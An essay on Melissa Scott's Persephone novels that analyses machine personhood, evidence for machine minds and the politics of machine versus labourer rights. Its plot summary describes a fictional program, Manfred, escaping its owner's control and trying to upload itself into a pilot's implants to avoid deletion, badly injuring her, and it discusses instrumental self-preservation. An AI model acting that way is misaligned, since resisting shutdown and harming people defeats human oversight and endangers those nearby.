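# Melissa Scott's Science Fiction on Artificial Minds and AI Personhood

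## Melissa Scott and the world of her two novels

Melissa Scott is an American science fiction writer, born in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1960. Two of her novels, *Dreamships* (1992) and *Dreaming Metal* (1997), are about whether a computer program could be a person, with a person's claim to rights. Both take place on Persephone, a planet where people live underground and the poorest workers themselves lack full rights. *Dreamships* centers on Manfred, a program that seems to be a person but proves to be an imitation, and *Dreaming Metal* centers on Celeste, a program that appears to have a real mind.

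Scott earned a history degree at Harvard in 1981 and then a doctorate in comparative history at Brandeis University. She was selling fiction well before she finished the doctorate, according to *Melissa Scott* (1999), a profile in the science fiction trade magazine Locus. Her first novel, *The Game Beyond* (1984), is about the succession to an interstellar throne, and the SF Encyclopedia's *Scott, Melissa* says it skilfully uses parallels to the Roman Empire. Scott told Locus that the book was probably a response to *Dune* and to four years of social history. She had been wondering how bureaucracies work and how an aristocracy could exist in a society long past its French Revolution.

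In 1986 Scott won the John W. Campbell Award for Best New Writer (now the Astounding Award), at least partly for *Five-Twelfths of Heaven*, the first of three novels about an aspiring space pilot. Four of her books have since won Lambda Literary Awards, which go to LGBT writing. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Melissa Scott Titles* lists them as *Trouble and Her Friends* (1994), *Shadow Man* (1995), *Point of Dreams* (2001, with Lisa A. Barnett) and *Death by Silver* (2013, with Amy Griswold).

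Queer characters appear throughout Scott's fiction, but she seldom makes their sexuality the subject of the story, according to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Melissa Elaine Scott (1960–)*. Liz Bourke, who reviewed the two Persephone novels together for Reactor, noted that every named character who feels attraction to anyone is queer, and that nobody in the books treats this as remarkable. Scott told Locus that science fiction let her write a world "where that's not the contested issue"; the contested issues on Persephone are labour and machines.

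### Two novels or three

Tor Books published *Dreamships*, Scott's first novel to appear in hardcover, in 1992. Kirkus Reviews' *Dreamships* gives the date as 1 June, but Black Gate's retrospective *Vintage Treasures* gives it as May, with a paperback in July 1993. Tor published *Dreaming Metal* in July 1997, and it tied for 23rd place among science fiction novels in the 1998 Locus poll.

Sources disagree about whether *Dreamships* and *Dreaming Metal* make up the whole series. The SF Encyclopedia lists a "Dreamships sequence" of three books, with *Burning Bright* (1993) in the middle. Fantastic Fiction lists *Dreaming Metal* as the second book and omits *Burning Bright*, and Black Gate also counts only one sequel. *Burning Bright* has a different heroine, the pilot and game designer Quinn Lioe, and is set on a different planet, which lies on the trade route between a human empire and an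 alien one. Its plot involves a vast shared role-playing game. Publishers Weekly still found in it some of the interest in virtual reality seen in *Dreamships*, "but in a much different context".

Scott's own usage favours counting two books, at least on the subject of machine persons. In *Interview with Melissa Scott (FINDERS)*, Thornton (2019) asked her about a "Dreamships trilogy" and its treatment of artificial intelligence. Scott answered by naming *Dreamships* and *Dreaming Metal*, with their dates, and did not mention *Burning Bright*.

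### Muskets and metaphors

Scott received her doctorate in the year *Dreamships* came out. *Guest Lecturer Melissa Scott*, an interview from the Odyssey Writing Workshop, a school for fantasy and science fiction writers, gives the title of her dissertation as "The Victory of the Ancients: Tactics, Technology, and the Use of Classical Precedent". Scott studied how early modern soldiers worked out how to fight with gunpowder weapons, especially the musket. They took Greek and Roman warfare as their model, although it predated guns. She then traced how these classical models and the guns influenced each other as the weapons continued to develop.

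She told Thornton that the old models "carried inappropriate baggage even as they provided useful scaffolding". A familiar model gives people a way to start using a device they do not yet understand, but it also brings assumptions that were true of the old thing and may be false of the new one. People who are thinking with the model are badly placed to notice which assumptions still hold.

Her modern example is the internet. People imagined it as a place almost from the start, though she thinks they could just as usefully have imagined it as an intricately joined text, a conversation or a symphony. They also borrowed the language of magic, with coding wizards, daemons and industry leaders as gods. Scott grants that this language describes how computers feel to most users, who click on a word and get a result without knowing why. But she suspects that it also has political effects, and doubts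 that the leading figures in technology companies would have as much social power if the public did not see them as sorcerers.

In the interview, she connects these ideas with her novel *Night Sky Mine* (1996), in which programs have grown complex enough to behave like living organisms. She does not apply them to the Persephone books, but they fit those books too. A program that does skilled work and seems to have a character of its own is a new kind of thing, and Persephone's people understand it through two old models. They see it either as a tool that somebody owns or as an oppressed person who deserves freedom. Treating programs as tools is reasonable for nearly every program on the planet, but it would be a terrible wrong to one that had a mind. The liberation model would suit that one program, but people who believe in it could be fooled by a convincing imitation. Much of the plot of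 both books comes from people who hold one of these models and meet a case it doesn't fit.

Scott's background as a historian also shows in the detail of the books. She told the Odyssey Writing Workshop that she wants to know how things work, "whether it's the magic system or the FTL [faster-than-light] drive" or the levels of a city's transit system, what using them feels like, and how they shape a society. She works out much of this before she has a plot. Not everyone has enjoyed the result. Publishers Weekly's review of *Dreamships* judged the story thin and the atmosphere padding, though good enough to forgive. In *Book Review of Dreamships* (2005), a reader who had got a third of the way through felt that not much had happened yet. But the background matters a good deal to the question of machine rights, because what a machine's freedom would mean on Persephone depends on who else there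 is free.

### Who lives where on Persephone

The surface of Persephone is almost too hot to live on, so people live in levels below ground. Most of these levels belong to one city, and wealthier people live deeper.

Bourke's Reactor column sorts the inhabitants into four groups. Rich "underworlders" live on the city's lowest levels, and "midworlders" are comfortably off. "Yanquis" have fewer advantages, but more rights than the lowest-ranked group, the planet's contract labourers and their descendants. Scott's characters call them "coolies", historically a slur for Asian labourers. Two of the names refer to a level of the city and two to ethnic background, which makes the system hard to learn while reading. The blog review *Dreaming Metal* (2013) is by a reader who started with the second novel and took a while to work out everyone's allegiances and grievances. The same reviewer liked that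 this future is not overwhelmingly white and that its older traditions have kept changing and combining.

The contract labourers come from another planet, Freya. StoryBundle's *Dreaming Metal by Melissa Scott* reprints a scene from the second novel in which the narrator, a stage conjurer named Celinde Fortune, remarks that most of the labourers are "not citizens at all". The guitarist Niantai Li arrived at the age of two or three with a mother whom Fortune describes as a draftee, which suggests she had little choice about coming. Li's bandmate Jaantje Dhao belongs to the third generation of his family on Persephone, but people still class him with the newcomers.

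Fortune doubts that Dhao can read more than the standard glyphs, the simple signs that appear on public displays beside "realprint", or full text, so he gets less than she does from the same news screen. She is also careful to pronounce his name properly, which suggests that not everybody does. Li and Dhao do have friends across class lines, and their band plays in one of the city's good theatres. But although Li came to Persephone as a small child and Dhao's family has been there for three generations, they still belong to a group whose members mostly lack citizenship.

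### Overseers, constructs and who owns them

Reverdy Jian, the main character of *Dreamships* and one of three in *Dreaming Metal*, is a freelance pilot. To travel faster than light, her ship enters a state the novels call Drive, which takes it into a kind of space where human senses are useless. She therefore works inside a virtual reality that shows this space as a landscape, which Publishers Weekly says she chooses herself, and she steers the ship by finding her way through it. She is helped by a specialised program called the overseer, which, according to Bourke in Reactor, supports the artificial reality that lets a pilot interpret what is outside. Drive is based on the idea in Scott's dissertation, because the pilot crosses something incomprehensible by treating it as something familiar.

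The *Book Review of Dreamships* doubts that anyone could keep a consistent image in mind for hours. If pilots can, they spend those hours working closely with a program, and few people on the planet would be better placed to notice when one program differs from the rest.

Many people on Persephone have implants that connect them to computers. In one scene from *Dreaming Metal*, Fortune presses a spot between the bones of her forearm to bring up a control disk, and the theatre lobby fills with coloured control bars and security beams that other people there cannot see. Her cousin, the musician Fanning Jones, has simpler implants and only basic clearance to the theatre's systems.

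An overseer is one type of construct, the novels' word for a sophisticated program that does skilled work and can seem to have a personality. Kirkus Reviews calls the constructs that help pilots "near-sentient", and these are ordinary commercial products, so it is not unusual for a program on Persephone to seem like a person.

Constructs are legally property, so buyers and sellers have no legal reason to ask what a construct would prefer. The novels treat these sales as routine. Manfred's owner plans to sell it to a large corporation, which would probably alter it irreversibly to suit many kinds of ship. Fortune needs more computing power to run the humanoid robots in her stage act. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Dreaming Metal*, she acquires a Spelvin construct that Jian has grown uneasy about and decided to sell. She connects it to her existing equipment, and it becomes part of Celeste.

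Characters in the novels reserve the term "true AI" for a machine that really has a mind. The public argues fiercely over whether one exists or could exist. The Dreampeace movement campaigns for legal rights for artificial intelligences, and the publisher's description of *Dreamships* on Risingshadow calls it a civil rights movement. Realpeace campaigns for the contract labourers and against machine rights, sometimes with violence.

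### What it would take to be a person

In these books, a person is a being that counts as someone rather than something, and so can hold rights. Personhood is not the same as being human, which is why Manfred's case is open to argument. It makes a being eligible for rights, but society may still refuse to grant them. Niantai Li, for example, is plainly a person, but that alone does not make her a citizen. Scott told Thornton that people vaguely agree on granting personhood to any being above some threshold, usually of intelligence, but disagree about where the threshold lies.

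The novels raise three separate questions. One is whether a given machine has a mind. The answer is a fact about the machine and does not depend on anyone's opinion, including its designer's.

Another question is how anyone could tell whether a machine is a person. This is unusually hard on Persephone, because ordinary constructs already behave a little like people, and a gifted programmer with a motive could make one behave very much like a person. Someone judging the question might rely on long acquaintance with the machine or on expert analysis of its code, and the two methods may lead to different conclusions.

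What a machine with a mind would be owed is a moral and political question that inspecting the program cannot settle. On Persephone, it involves everyone else who is waiting for rights. The union workers in *Dreamships* want human rights dealt with first, and someone could agree with them and still fully accept that a machine can think.

Since the questions are separate, a society can get one right and another wrong. People might keep buying and selling a program whose mind nobody has detected, or win full legal rights for one that only imitates a mind. Reviewers have tended to run the questions together. Publishers Weekly went from the possibility that Manfred is sentient to whether AIs have the same rights as humans, without discussing how anyone would find out if it was sentient. Bourke came closer to separating the questions in Reactor. She wrote that the characters of *Dreaming Metal*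 have to ask whether the AI is real or whether they are seeing more than is there, and what they owe it if it is real. She connected their doubt with the theatre where much of the book takes place, since a conjurer's job is to make people see what isn't there. When Jian starts work with Manfred in *Dreamships*, she has no professional training in illusion and can judge the program only by its behaviour.

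## Dreamships: is Manfred a person or an imitation?

Jian meets Manfred, a ship's overseer, through a job. Meredalia Mitexi, a very rich woman who programs overseers herself, hires Jian and her partners, Imre Vaughn and a man known as Red, to fly Manfred's custom-built ship to the planet Refuge. They are to bring back Mitexi's brother Venya, an almost legendary designer of constructs who created Manfred. According to Kirkus Reviews, Venya vanished soon after his employer, the company Kagami, suppressed his claim to have created a true AI.

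The pilots are wary from the start because the ship is experimental and a mistake in the overseer's code could make them crash. They also find their employer evasive, so they secretly investigate what she really wants.

### What Jian sees in Manfred

Most overseers only do their job, but Manfred follows people around the ship and chats with them as a human would, according to one Goodreads reviewer. The crew find it far more sophisticated than any overseer they have worked with. The ship has maze-like rooms that an artist made by hand, and they unnerve Jian, who is used to ships that are simply transport. She becomes more and more convinced that Manfred might be sentient, meaning that it has experiences of its own.

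The website SF Reviews, which gave the novel one point out of five, complains that Jian "jumped to her conclusion on remarkably sparse evidence". The criticism is partly fair, since a clever programmer could give a program good conversation and an unusual manner. But Jian knows ordinary overseers well, and for much of the book she seems to suspect that Manfred is a person rather than firmly believe it. That suspicion is enough to justify some caution, because protecting a program with no mind would waste some effort and perhaps her career, whereas helping to destroy a person could not be undone.

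One of Jian's crewmates does not believe that a sentient machine is possible, according to *Book Review of Dreamships*. According to Bourke's column in Reactor, Vaughn and Jian both come to suspect that Manfred is a true AI, so the sceptic is either Red or Vaughn before he changed his mind. This doubt differs from the one SF Reviews raises. Someone who thinks that Jian has too little evidence could change their mind after another month with Manfred, but someone who thinks machine minds are impossible will attribute anything Manfred does to good programming. The two crewmates never argue the point very hard, and the novel would have benefited from a determined sceptic on board.

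Meredalia does not think that Manfred is intelligent. She legally controls the ship and its overseer, and Kirkus Reviews says she plans to hand Manfred over to Kagami, the company that suppressed her brother Venya's claim. Reviewers differ about Venya's role. According to the *Book Review of Dreamships*, Manfred would be damaged after the sale, as the buyer adapted the program for other ships. SF Reviews says she fetches Venya so that he can cut Manfred back until it can never become conscious, and that she plans to sell it only then.

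The difference affects how we should judge Meredalia. An owner who alters a program to make it sell better may never have taken seriously the idea that it has a mind. But if Meredalia wants to remove the possibility of consciousness, she must think that possibility exists. She would also be settling the question of Manfred's rights by keeping it from coming up.

### The voyage home and the riots

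The crew find Venya easily. On the way back he sabotages the ship so that it cannot leave Drive, and he later kills himself. The *Book Review of Dreamships* presumes that he wanted to save Manfred from destruction. This was an odd way to do it, because Manfred was the ship's overseer and would have been lost with it. In his Goodreads review, Peter Tillman also remembers Mitexi crashing the system and nearly losing the ship, and he wonders why nobody had brought backups of Manfred.

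Jian and her partners manage to bring the ship home, and on the way she makes a private copy of Manfred. The original belongs to Meredalia, and Jian has no idea what to do with the copy, which may be a second person if Manfred is one.

The crew return to heavy publicity because Venya was well known and machine rights were already widely debated. Dreampeace wants to make Manfred its test case for those rights. Riots break out between its supporters and union workers who want human rights settled first, and Jian receives death threats. Scott's website calls these events the "Manfred riots" and sets *Dreaming Metal* five years after them.

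Tillman and the *Book Review of Dreamships* both find it hard to believe that people would care so much about the rights of machines that did not exist yet. The complaint is fair, although people do campaign over technologies well before they arrive. It also matters to the plot, because Dreampeace had no such machine to defend, and anyone who wanted the movement to succeed had a strong reason to produce one.

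The original Manfred, meanwhile, manipulates the local computer network, arranges its own download and has the result delivered to Jian. After several mishaps and more manipulation, it ends up with the machine-rights campaigners. Jian takes her own copy to Lyardin, another brilliant programmer, and asks her to find out what it is.

Lyardin discovers that the copy is imperfect because Jian had to improvise while making it, but she decides that enough of the program survives for her to judge. She concludes that Manfred is not intelligent. Venya programmed it to act as if it were, to help the machine-rights movement. While Lyardin works on the copy, the authorities close in on the original. To escape deletion, it tries to download itself into the implants in Jian's body. The attempt fails, and Jian survives but needs artificial eyes and other replacements for what was badly injured.

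The *Book Review of Dreamships* is the fullest account of these last chapters, and shorter notices support its main points. A 2023 StoryGraph reviewer was very disappointed that an AI that might have passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, turned out to be "a scam". In reviews of the sequel, Publishers Weekly described Jian as a pilot whom an AI had nearly murdered, and Kirkus Reviews (1997) called Manfred "near-intelligent" and "murderous".

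### From behaviour to a mind

Jian's reasoning on the ship comes down to a short argument:

1. Manfred behaves the way a being with a mind behaves.
2. When something behaves that way, the best explanation is that it has a mind.
3. So Manfred probably has a mind.

We all rely on a similar argument with other people, since nobody can observe another person's experience directly. It works well for people because of the second premise. Nobody built your neighbour to convince you that they can think, so if they show signs of thought, thinking is by far the most likely cause.

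With Manfred, the second premise fails. The blurb on Risingshadow describes Venya as a founder of Dreampeace. He also had a professional grievance, because Kagami had suppressed his claim to have made a true AI. He was one of the few people able to write a program that acted like a person, and he had at least two reasons to do it. If he set out to produce the signs of a mind, they would appear whether or not Manfred had one, so Jian can no longer use them to tell which is the case.

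An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose Jian starts out thinking that one overseer in a thousand has a mind. Suppose also that an overseer with a mind would behave like Manfred nine times out of ten, and an ordinary mindless one only one time in a hundred. After watching Manfred, she should put the chance that it has a mind at about 8 per cent, which is far from certain but a good reason not to let anyone cut the program up. Now suppose she learns that the designer was trying to make a mindless program act this way, and was good enough to succeed nine times out of ten. The behaviour is then equally likely with or without a mind, so her estimate should go back to one in a thousand. Even if she thinks there is only a fifty-fifty chance that he was faking it, her estimate should fall to about 0.2 per cent.

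Her estimate does not fall below where it started in any of these cases. Discovering a motive cancels the evidence for a mind in Manfred, but it is not evidence against one. To conclude that Manfred has no mind, Lyardin needs evidence from the program itself.

Since *Dreamships* appeared in 1992, chatbots have given researchers a version of Jian's problem. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they can talk about feelings in a human way whether or not they have any. This can happen without anyone intending a fraud, as Venya did. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), warns that this mimicry will lead many users to see a human-like consciousness that is not there. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, in *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025), instead check a system's inner workings for features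 that scientific theories link to consciousness. Their approach is close to Lyardin's, except that they treat such features as making consciousness more or less likely and do not expect them to settle the matter.

### Is Lyardin right?

Lyardin concludes that Venya built Manfred to act like a mind, and that Manfred does not have one. The first claim is much easier to establish. If she finds routines in the code whose only use is to make listeners think somebody is there, the missing parts of the copy don't matter. To show that the program contains no mind, she has to be confident about all of it, including whatever Jian failed to copy. She may well be able to work out what the gaps must have held, but a damaged copy is weak evidence that something is absent.

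Even with a perfect copy, an explanation of how Manfred produces its behaviour would not by itself rule out a mind. A neuroscientist who could trace every word you speak back to the firing of cells in your brain would only have shown how you think. The answer depends on how Manfred produces its behaviour. If it picks its remarks from a stock that Venya wrote to sound thoughtful, then Venya did the thinking and Manfred is something like an elaborate recording. If it forms an idea of its situation, remembers what has happened to it and works out what to do next, then it has quite a lot of what we usually mean by a mind, whatever Venya intended.

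Manfred's behavior on Persephone looks more like the second case. Venya was dead by then and could not have scripted a response to every event, yet the program escaped its owner's control and reached its supporters. It is hard to see how it could do that while only pretending to solve problems. So if Lyardin means that Manfred lacks intelligence in the everyday sense of being able to work things out, the plot is evidence against her. Her claim is easier to defend if she means that Manfred has no experiences. The verdict sounds more decisive than it is partly because reviewers switch between "intelligent", "sentient" and "conscious" when they describe the question, although these words mean different things.

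Another difficulty is that Venya, according to the *Book Review of Dreamships*, believed that Manfred was intelligent and seems to have died to protect it. That does not fit well with a cynical fraud. He might have died for the cause, knowing that the program was a fake and hoping that nobody would find out. Or he might have believed that he had made a mind and added human touches because he thought the public would not recognise it without them. In that case Lyardin would find the kind of code she expects from an imitation, and her conclusion would still be wrong. I would not put much weight on Venya's opinion, since he had a stake in the answer and Risingshadow's blurb calls him insane. But Lyardin could not learn his motive from the program alone.

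The *Book Review of Dreamships* objects that the characters accept Lyardin's word, when "one might think they would get a second opinion". This seems to me the best criticism of the plot. Dreampeace had good reason to ask for another examination, and the original Manfred was still running, so another programmer could have checked the parts that the copy lacked. Lyardin's verdict may still be true, since Scott decides what is true on Persephone. Kirkus Reviews seems to have accepted it when it called Manfred "near-intelligent", although Publishers Weekly called Manfred an AI. Either way, the characters should have wanted stronger grounds for believing Lyardin before anyone deleted the program.

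### Manfred's attempt to survive

Lyardin analyzed a copy of Manfred that Jian had made on the ship, so her analysis couldn't include anything the original did afterwards. The original's last act, fighting for its life, looks most like evidence of a mind. People fight for their lives because they have something to lose, and by this stage Manfred is no longer making conversation for an audience.

A program can resist deletion without caring about anything. Almost any goal is easier to reach if you are still running, so a program that can plan will tend to avoid being switched off, whether its goal is to steer ships or to win a court case for Dreampeace. Venya might also have written in a drive to survive, either because it would look convincing or because a deleted program is no use as a test case. Manfred's escape is good evidence that it can pursue a goal in new circumstances, but much weaker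 evidence that deletion would be bad for Manfred itself. One commenter at Black Gate found the book's dangerous AI more plausible than the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about a machine that destroys everything in pursuit of a trivial goal, though either machine could hurt people without hating them.

The harm to Jian doesn't count against Manfred's being a person either, since plenty of people would endanger somebody else to save themselves. Kirkus Reviews calls the construct "murderous", a word we normally keep for beings with intentions.

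### What readers made of it

Most complaints about *Dreamships* concern its slow pace and heavy description, but some readers also disliked how it handles the question of Manfred's mind. One Goodreads reader felt that Scott raises the nature of consciousness but never addresses it, and that the AI is really there to bring out the politics. This criticism is too harsh on the first two thirds of the story, where Jian has to decide how to treat something she can't be sure about, but it is fair about the ending, where an expert takes the decision away from her.

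Others liked the book much more. Kirkus Reviews thought its intelligent treatment of AI "rare and refreshing", and Dani Zweig, who reviewed the paperback on Usenet in June 1993, called it worth reading. Scott told Thornton that the novel was nominated for a Lambda Literary Award. On Goodreads, 337 of 560 ratings are four or five stars. One reader there found the human characters so artificial that Manfred began to seem the most real of the group, and roughly the same thing happens to Jian.

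The last few pages leave her own opinion unclear. The *Book Review of Dreamships* complains that she wakes up after her injuries with no new thoughts about AI. Another Goodreads reader remembers her going from disliking AI to rather liking it and back again. If Lyardin is right that Manfred was not a person, then nobody attacked her, and she has no more reason to resent Manfred than a falling rock. Otherwise, the person she tried to protect nearly killed her out of fear and then died. The StoryGraph reader who felt cheated by the "scam" went straight on to the second book, hoping that Scott would take the subject further.

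## Dreaming Metal: Celeste, and machine rights where human workers lack them

*Dreaming Metal* opens five years after the riots over Manfred, and most of it takes place among entertainers. Celinde Fortune, the conjurer, performs at the Tin Hau, one of several theatres that Persephone's people call Empires. Her act depends on *karakuri*, lifelike automata that share their name with the mechanical puppets of old Japan. She likes her audience to lose track of which figures on stage are human.

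Fortune gets Jian's Spelvin construct, a SHYmate 294, through her cousin Fanning Jones, who knows Jian and runs the visual effects for the band Fire/Work. According to Kirkus Reviews, as soon as Fortune links the construct to her own equipment, the combined system asks for a name and becomes Celeste.

If Lyardin was right, Venya Mitexi built Manfred to convince people that it had a mind. Celeste, by contrast, comes from a conjurer's attempt to improve her show. The 2013 blog review *Dreaming Metal* takes one of Scott's questions to be whether a machine mind needs deliberate effort or could develop by accident. The idea that one could develop by accident is not absurd, since nobody planned human minds.

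It is less clear which part of the accident produced Celeste's mind. The publisher's description at Powell's credits Fortune, who combines two chips in a new way. Athena Andreadis, who chose the novel for StoryBundle, wrote that Jian's construct "may have achieved true consciousness". Jian's unease before the sale fits Andreadis's version. That version reflects badly on Jian, who spent much of the first book trying to stop Meredalia from handing over a program that might be a person and may now have sold one herself. If the mind began only when Fortune joined the parts, Jian sold a component, but returning it to her might kill Celeste.

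One Goodreads reader notices that Fortune has a similar history, because she is what surgeons could save of a pair of conjoined twins. Fortune has better reason than most people to accept that an unusual joining can produce a person.

### What Celeste does

Jian's earlier argument from behaviour is stronger for Celeste than it was for Manfred, because nobody had a political reason to fake Celeste's mind. When Celeste acts like a person, fraud is no longer the obvious explanation.

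Asking for a name is still weak evidence. Many ordinary programs ask for one during setup, and a construct newly connected to other equipment might do the same. The request would be stronger evidence if Celeste later cared about the name, for example by objecting when people used a different one.

Celeste's music is better evidence, because Fortune wanted the construct to move automata around a stage and had no need of a musician. Celeste loves to play, according to Kirkus Reviews, and jams with Fire/Work. Players in a jam session don't know in advance what the others will do, so Celeste couldn't rely on prepared responses for long. Celeste has to follow the other players and offer something they can follow. A machine could have that skill without enjoying anything, so the preference for music is more telling. One Goodreads reader wrote of Celeste that "She just wants to play music". Manfred's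 aims all suited either its designer's cause or its own survival, but Celeste's music doesn't seem to serve anyone's plan.

People on Persephone also have less reason to dismiss Celeste as a musician for having no ears, because they already know that someone can take part in music without hearing it as others do. Many of the contract labourers are deaf, some through heredity and some from industrial work, and they have their own performers. Micki Tantai, one of the planet's stars, is a sign dancer.

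When Realpeace finds out about Celeste and burns the Tin Hau, Celeste "saves the day", as Kirkus Reviews puts it. A Goodreads reader who has reread the novel repeatedly thinks that something Celeste does marks the difference between artificial and human intelligence, and connects it with altruism. The reader probably means the rescue during the fire. The rescue is harder to explain away than Manfred's attempt to survive, since few goals give a program a reason to save other people.

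Celeste may still have been following instructions. A construct that runs a stage show full of moving machinery presumably has some about keeping people safe, and protecting its owner may be part of its job. Altruism would also be a poor test of personhood, because selfish people are still people, and a bee that dies defending its hive probably isn't thinking of the others. If Persephone gave rights only to machines that had rescued humans, it would hold them to a higher standard than anyone else.

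### A mind in a conjuring act

Fortune had spent years making machines look alive, and Publishers Weekly says she is famous for the grace she gives her robots. The equipment she linked to Jian's construct was therefore already good at making people feel that somebody was there. Some of what seems personal in Celeste may come from that equipment, although nobody set out to fake a mind.

A stage illusion, however, works under narrow conditions. The conjurer controls where the audience sits and what it sees, and the audience goes home after the show. Celeste convinces people backstage, including Fortune, who knows how the tricks work. Conjurers have a good record of catching this kind of deception, and Harry Houdini spent much of the 1920s exposing fake mediums. But Houdini was looking for a trickster. Fortune has no trickster to catch, so she would have to discover that she had fooled herself.

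She also has a reason not to examine Celeste too closely. According to a Goodreads reviewer, she quickly grows fond of Celeste and does not want to give it up to anyone. Her fondness may be a reasonable response to a new friend, or it may come from spending all day with a very good automaton.

Music causes a related difficulty. Liz Bourke, in Reactor, calls music the art of making people feel for something that isn't quite tangible. A singer can make a theatre cry over a loss that never happened, so an audience's feelings are poor evidence about the performer's. Jones and his band have better evidence because they play with Celeste and can tell whether it is responding to them, but even they cannot hear whether it feels anything.

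Readers face the same problem because they see Celeste only from outside. Fortune and Jones tell their chapters in the first person, Scott writes Jian's in the third, and Celeste is not a viewpoint character.

### How the novel leaves Celeste

Reviewers are cautious about calling Celeste a true AI. Kirkus Reviews says it "seems to demonstrate true AI", and Marsha Valance, in the library magazine VOYA, says it "might be attaining true AI". The blog review *Dreaming Metal* found a few answers to Scott's questions "but nothing completely definitive". Publishers Weekly sounds surer, and considers Fortune lucky that Realpeace doesn't know how intelligent the program really is, but that remark is about intelligence, not experience. The reviews don't settle whether Celeste has a mind, but the story leans strongly towards a real one, and readers who come away believing in Celeste are probably reading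 it as Scott intended.

The public on Persephone never gets to decide about Celeste. One Goodreads reader was pleased that, after so much grand talk about technology, "a choice is made and the revolutionary discovery is hidden". According to Valance, Jian helps Fortune preserve Celeste, despite what Manfred did to Jian. Celeste then leaves the conjuring act and joins Fire/Work, a sensible place to hide a thinking machine because the band's shows already depend on programmed effects.

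Keeping the secret makes sense while Realpeace is burning theatres, but it doesn't change the law. Kirkus Reviews notes that Celeste joins the band "with Celinde's blessing", which Celeste legally needs because a construct is property. A different owner could have refused or sold Celeste, and what happens to the next construct like it will also depend on who buys it.

### The shooting of Micki Tantai

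In the scene that StoryBundle reprints, Fortune is in the lobby of the Tin Hau before a matinee when the guitarist Niantai Li brings news that somebody has shot Tantai, the main face of the hugely popular band Hati. Li's bandmate Jaantje Dhao has seen the news clip. Tantai was arriving at a benefit for a girl who had recently been beaten up when a small man jumped out of the crowd with a gun, and Tantai fell. The city restricts guns fairly successfully, so the weapon frightens people almost as much as the attack does.

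Li blames Realpeace at once, while another woman insists that it can't have been them. Nobody has officially claimed the shooting, but Publishers Weekly says that Realpeace killed Hati's leader because the band supported AI rights, and Kirkus Reviews says that Realpeace bombed the band. But Tantai had offended the movement in more than one way. He was one of the few labourers who supported machine rights, and Hati also played fusion, which Realpeace thought was bad for the people it claimed to represent. Fire/Work has members from different classes, so it was already a likely target before Celeste began to play.

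A woman from another act asks whether the gunman was wearing a sarang, a garment from the labourers' home planet, Freya, and there is an awkward silence. Fortune explains that five years earlier even the oldest labourers had given up the sarang, but after the riots many of the politically active ones started wearing it again as a reminder of what Manfred had meant for them. If Manfred had been a true AI, and Dreampeace had won full rights for it, constructs would have had more rights than the labourers. The activists were certain that Dreampeace would have won.

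Manfred turned out to be an imitation, so none of this happened, but the labourers were understandably still afraid. They had watched a crowd of their neighbours demonstrate for a program's rights, after years in which far fewer people had cared about Freyans.

Realpeace's three leaders always appear on the news in the sarang and a traditional jacket. For them the sarang also stands for opposition to Persephone's Provisional Government and for a return to Freya. So a labourer might wear a sarang to demand citizenship on Persephone, and a Realpeace member might wear an identical one because he thinks labourers should leave the planet. Dhao looks away and tells the woman that he couldn't see. Even if he had seen what the gunman was wearing, she would not have learned much from it.

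### Dreampeace, Realpeace and Tantai

Dreampeace makes the simplest case. It argues that anything with a mind is a person, and that a society owes a person rights from the moment that person exists, whatever other injustices remain. It concludes that the law should be ready for a thinking machine now.

Celeste's history supports the demand for an early start. By the time anyone suspected a mind in the combined system, Jian had already sold part of it, and no law gave Fortune a reason to treat it as more than equipment. Telling Celeste to wait because other people are waiting would also be a poor answer. But Dreampeace has no reliable way to tell which machines qualify. A law that gave full rights to anything that seemed to have a mind would have given them to Manfred. A more modest law could forbid owners to delete or rebuild a construct whose status was in doubt until several experts had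 examined it, and a mistake would then do much less harm.

Realpeace argues that human workers should come first. The argument has some merit, because a government has limited time and goodwill for reform. If it freed one celebrated machine while leaving Dhao's family without citizenship after three generations, the labourers could reasonably conclude that it cared more about the machine. But even if workers should come first, that doesn't justify denying that others have a claim, or setting fire to a theatre where labourers work.

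The other argument is about jobs. Publishers Weekly says Realpeace sees anything resembling AI as a threat to the labourers' livelihood. The threat may well be real, but it comes mostly from machines that somebody owns. An owner can make a construct work all day without pay, and it cannot resign. If constructs with minds could refuse work or demand wages, they would be less attractive as replacements for people, so Realpeace's worry about jobs is partly an argument for machine rights. Giving rights to mindless constructs would make no sense, and withholding them would not save any jobs.

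Realpeace would have a better reply if machines could become full citizens. Jian, working alone, made a poor copy of Manfred during one voyage. A free program that could copy itself thousands of times might take many jobs, and if every copy had a vote, the copies could outvote the labourers soon after the labourers won the vote themselves. This is a good reason to be careful about which rights machines get, but it doesn't support keeping Celeste as property.

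Tantai argued that machine rights and labourers' rights were "two sides of the same coin", and he kept away from Dreampeace. Fortune calls his one of the few sane voices on the subject. His slogan could rest on consistency. If Celeste should have rights because it has a mind, then ancestry and place of birth don't matter, and nobody can justify giving Li fewer rights than Fortune. Likewise, labourers who say that their origins shouldn't count against them can hardly deny a machine rights because of its origins. Booklist's reviewer, quoted by StoryBundle, wrote that Scott "subtly links machine rights and the rights of any aggrieved minority".

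Tantai's position is the best of the three, but by tying the two causes together he made the labourers' strong case depend, in the public's mind, on a doubtful one. Nobody can seriously doubt that Li is a person, whereas any particular machine may be a fake. When Manfred proved to be an imitation, the disagreement over machine rights helped to break up Hati. The labourers would do better to rely on the same principle as the machines but argue their own case separately.

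A government doesn't have to be consistent, either. In 1869 the United States Congress passed the Fifteenth Amendment, which protected Black men's right to vote but left women out. Some campaigners for women's suffrage welcomed it as progress, but Elizabeth Cady Stanton and Susan B. Anthony opposed it, and the movement split. Persephone could likewise free its machines, call that progress and do nothing for the labourers.

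Even so, most of what Celeste needs would take nothing from the labourers. If nobody may sell, rebuild or delete Celeste, Li loses nothing she had before. Her standing would fall only relative to a machine's, which would be a real insult, and the remedy is to make her a citizen. But jobs, votes and political attention are limited, so the two groups could become rivals for them. Scott told Thornton that this tension was what interested her in both books. It exists mainly because Persephone treats its labourers so badly. If they were already citizens, rights for Celeste would not put a machine above them.

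### Reception

Readers have generally liked *Dreaming Metal* more than *Dreamships*. On Goodreads, about three quarters of its 298 ratings are four or five stars, against 60 per cent for the earlier book. Bourke also preferred it, and found it much quicker to get going. Valance gave it VOYA's top mark for quality, and the Minneapolis Star Tribune made it an "Editor Pick for 1997", according to Powell's. In a review that StoryBundle quotes, Locus liked that ordinary people go on working and having unhappy love affairs amid the bombs and assassinations.

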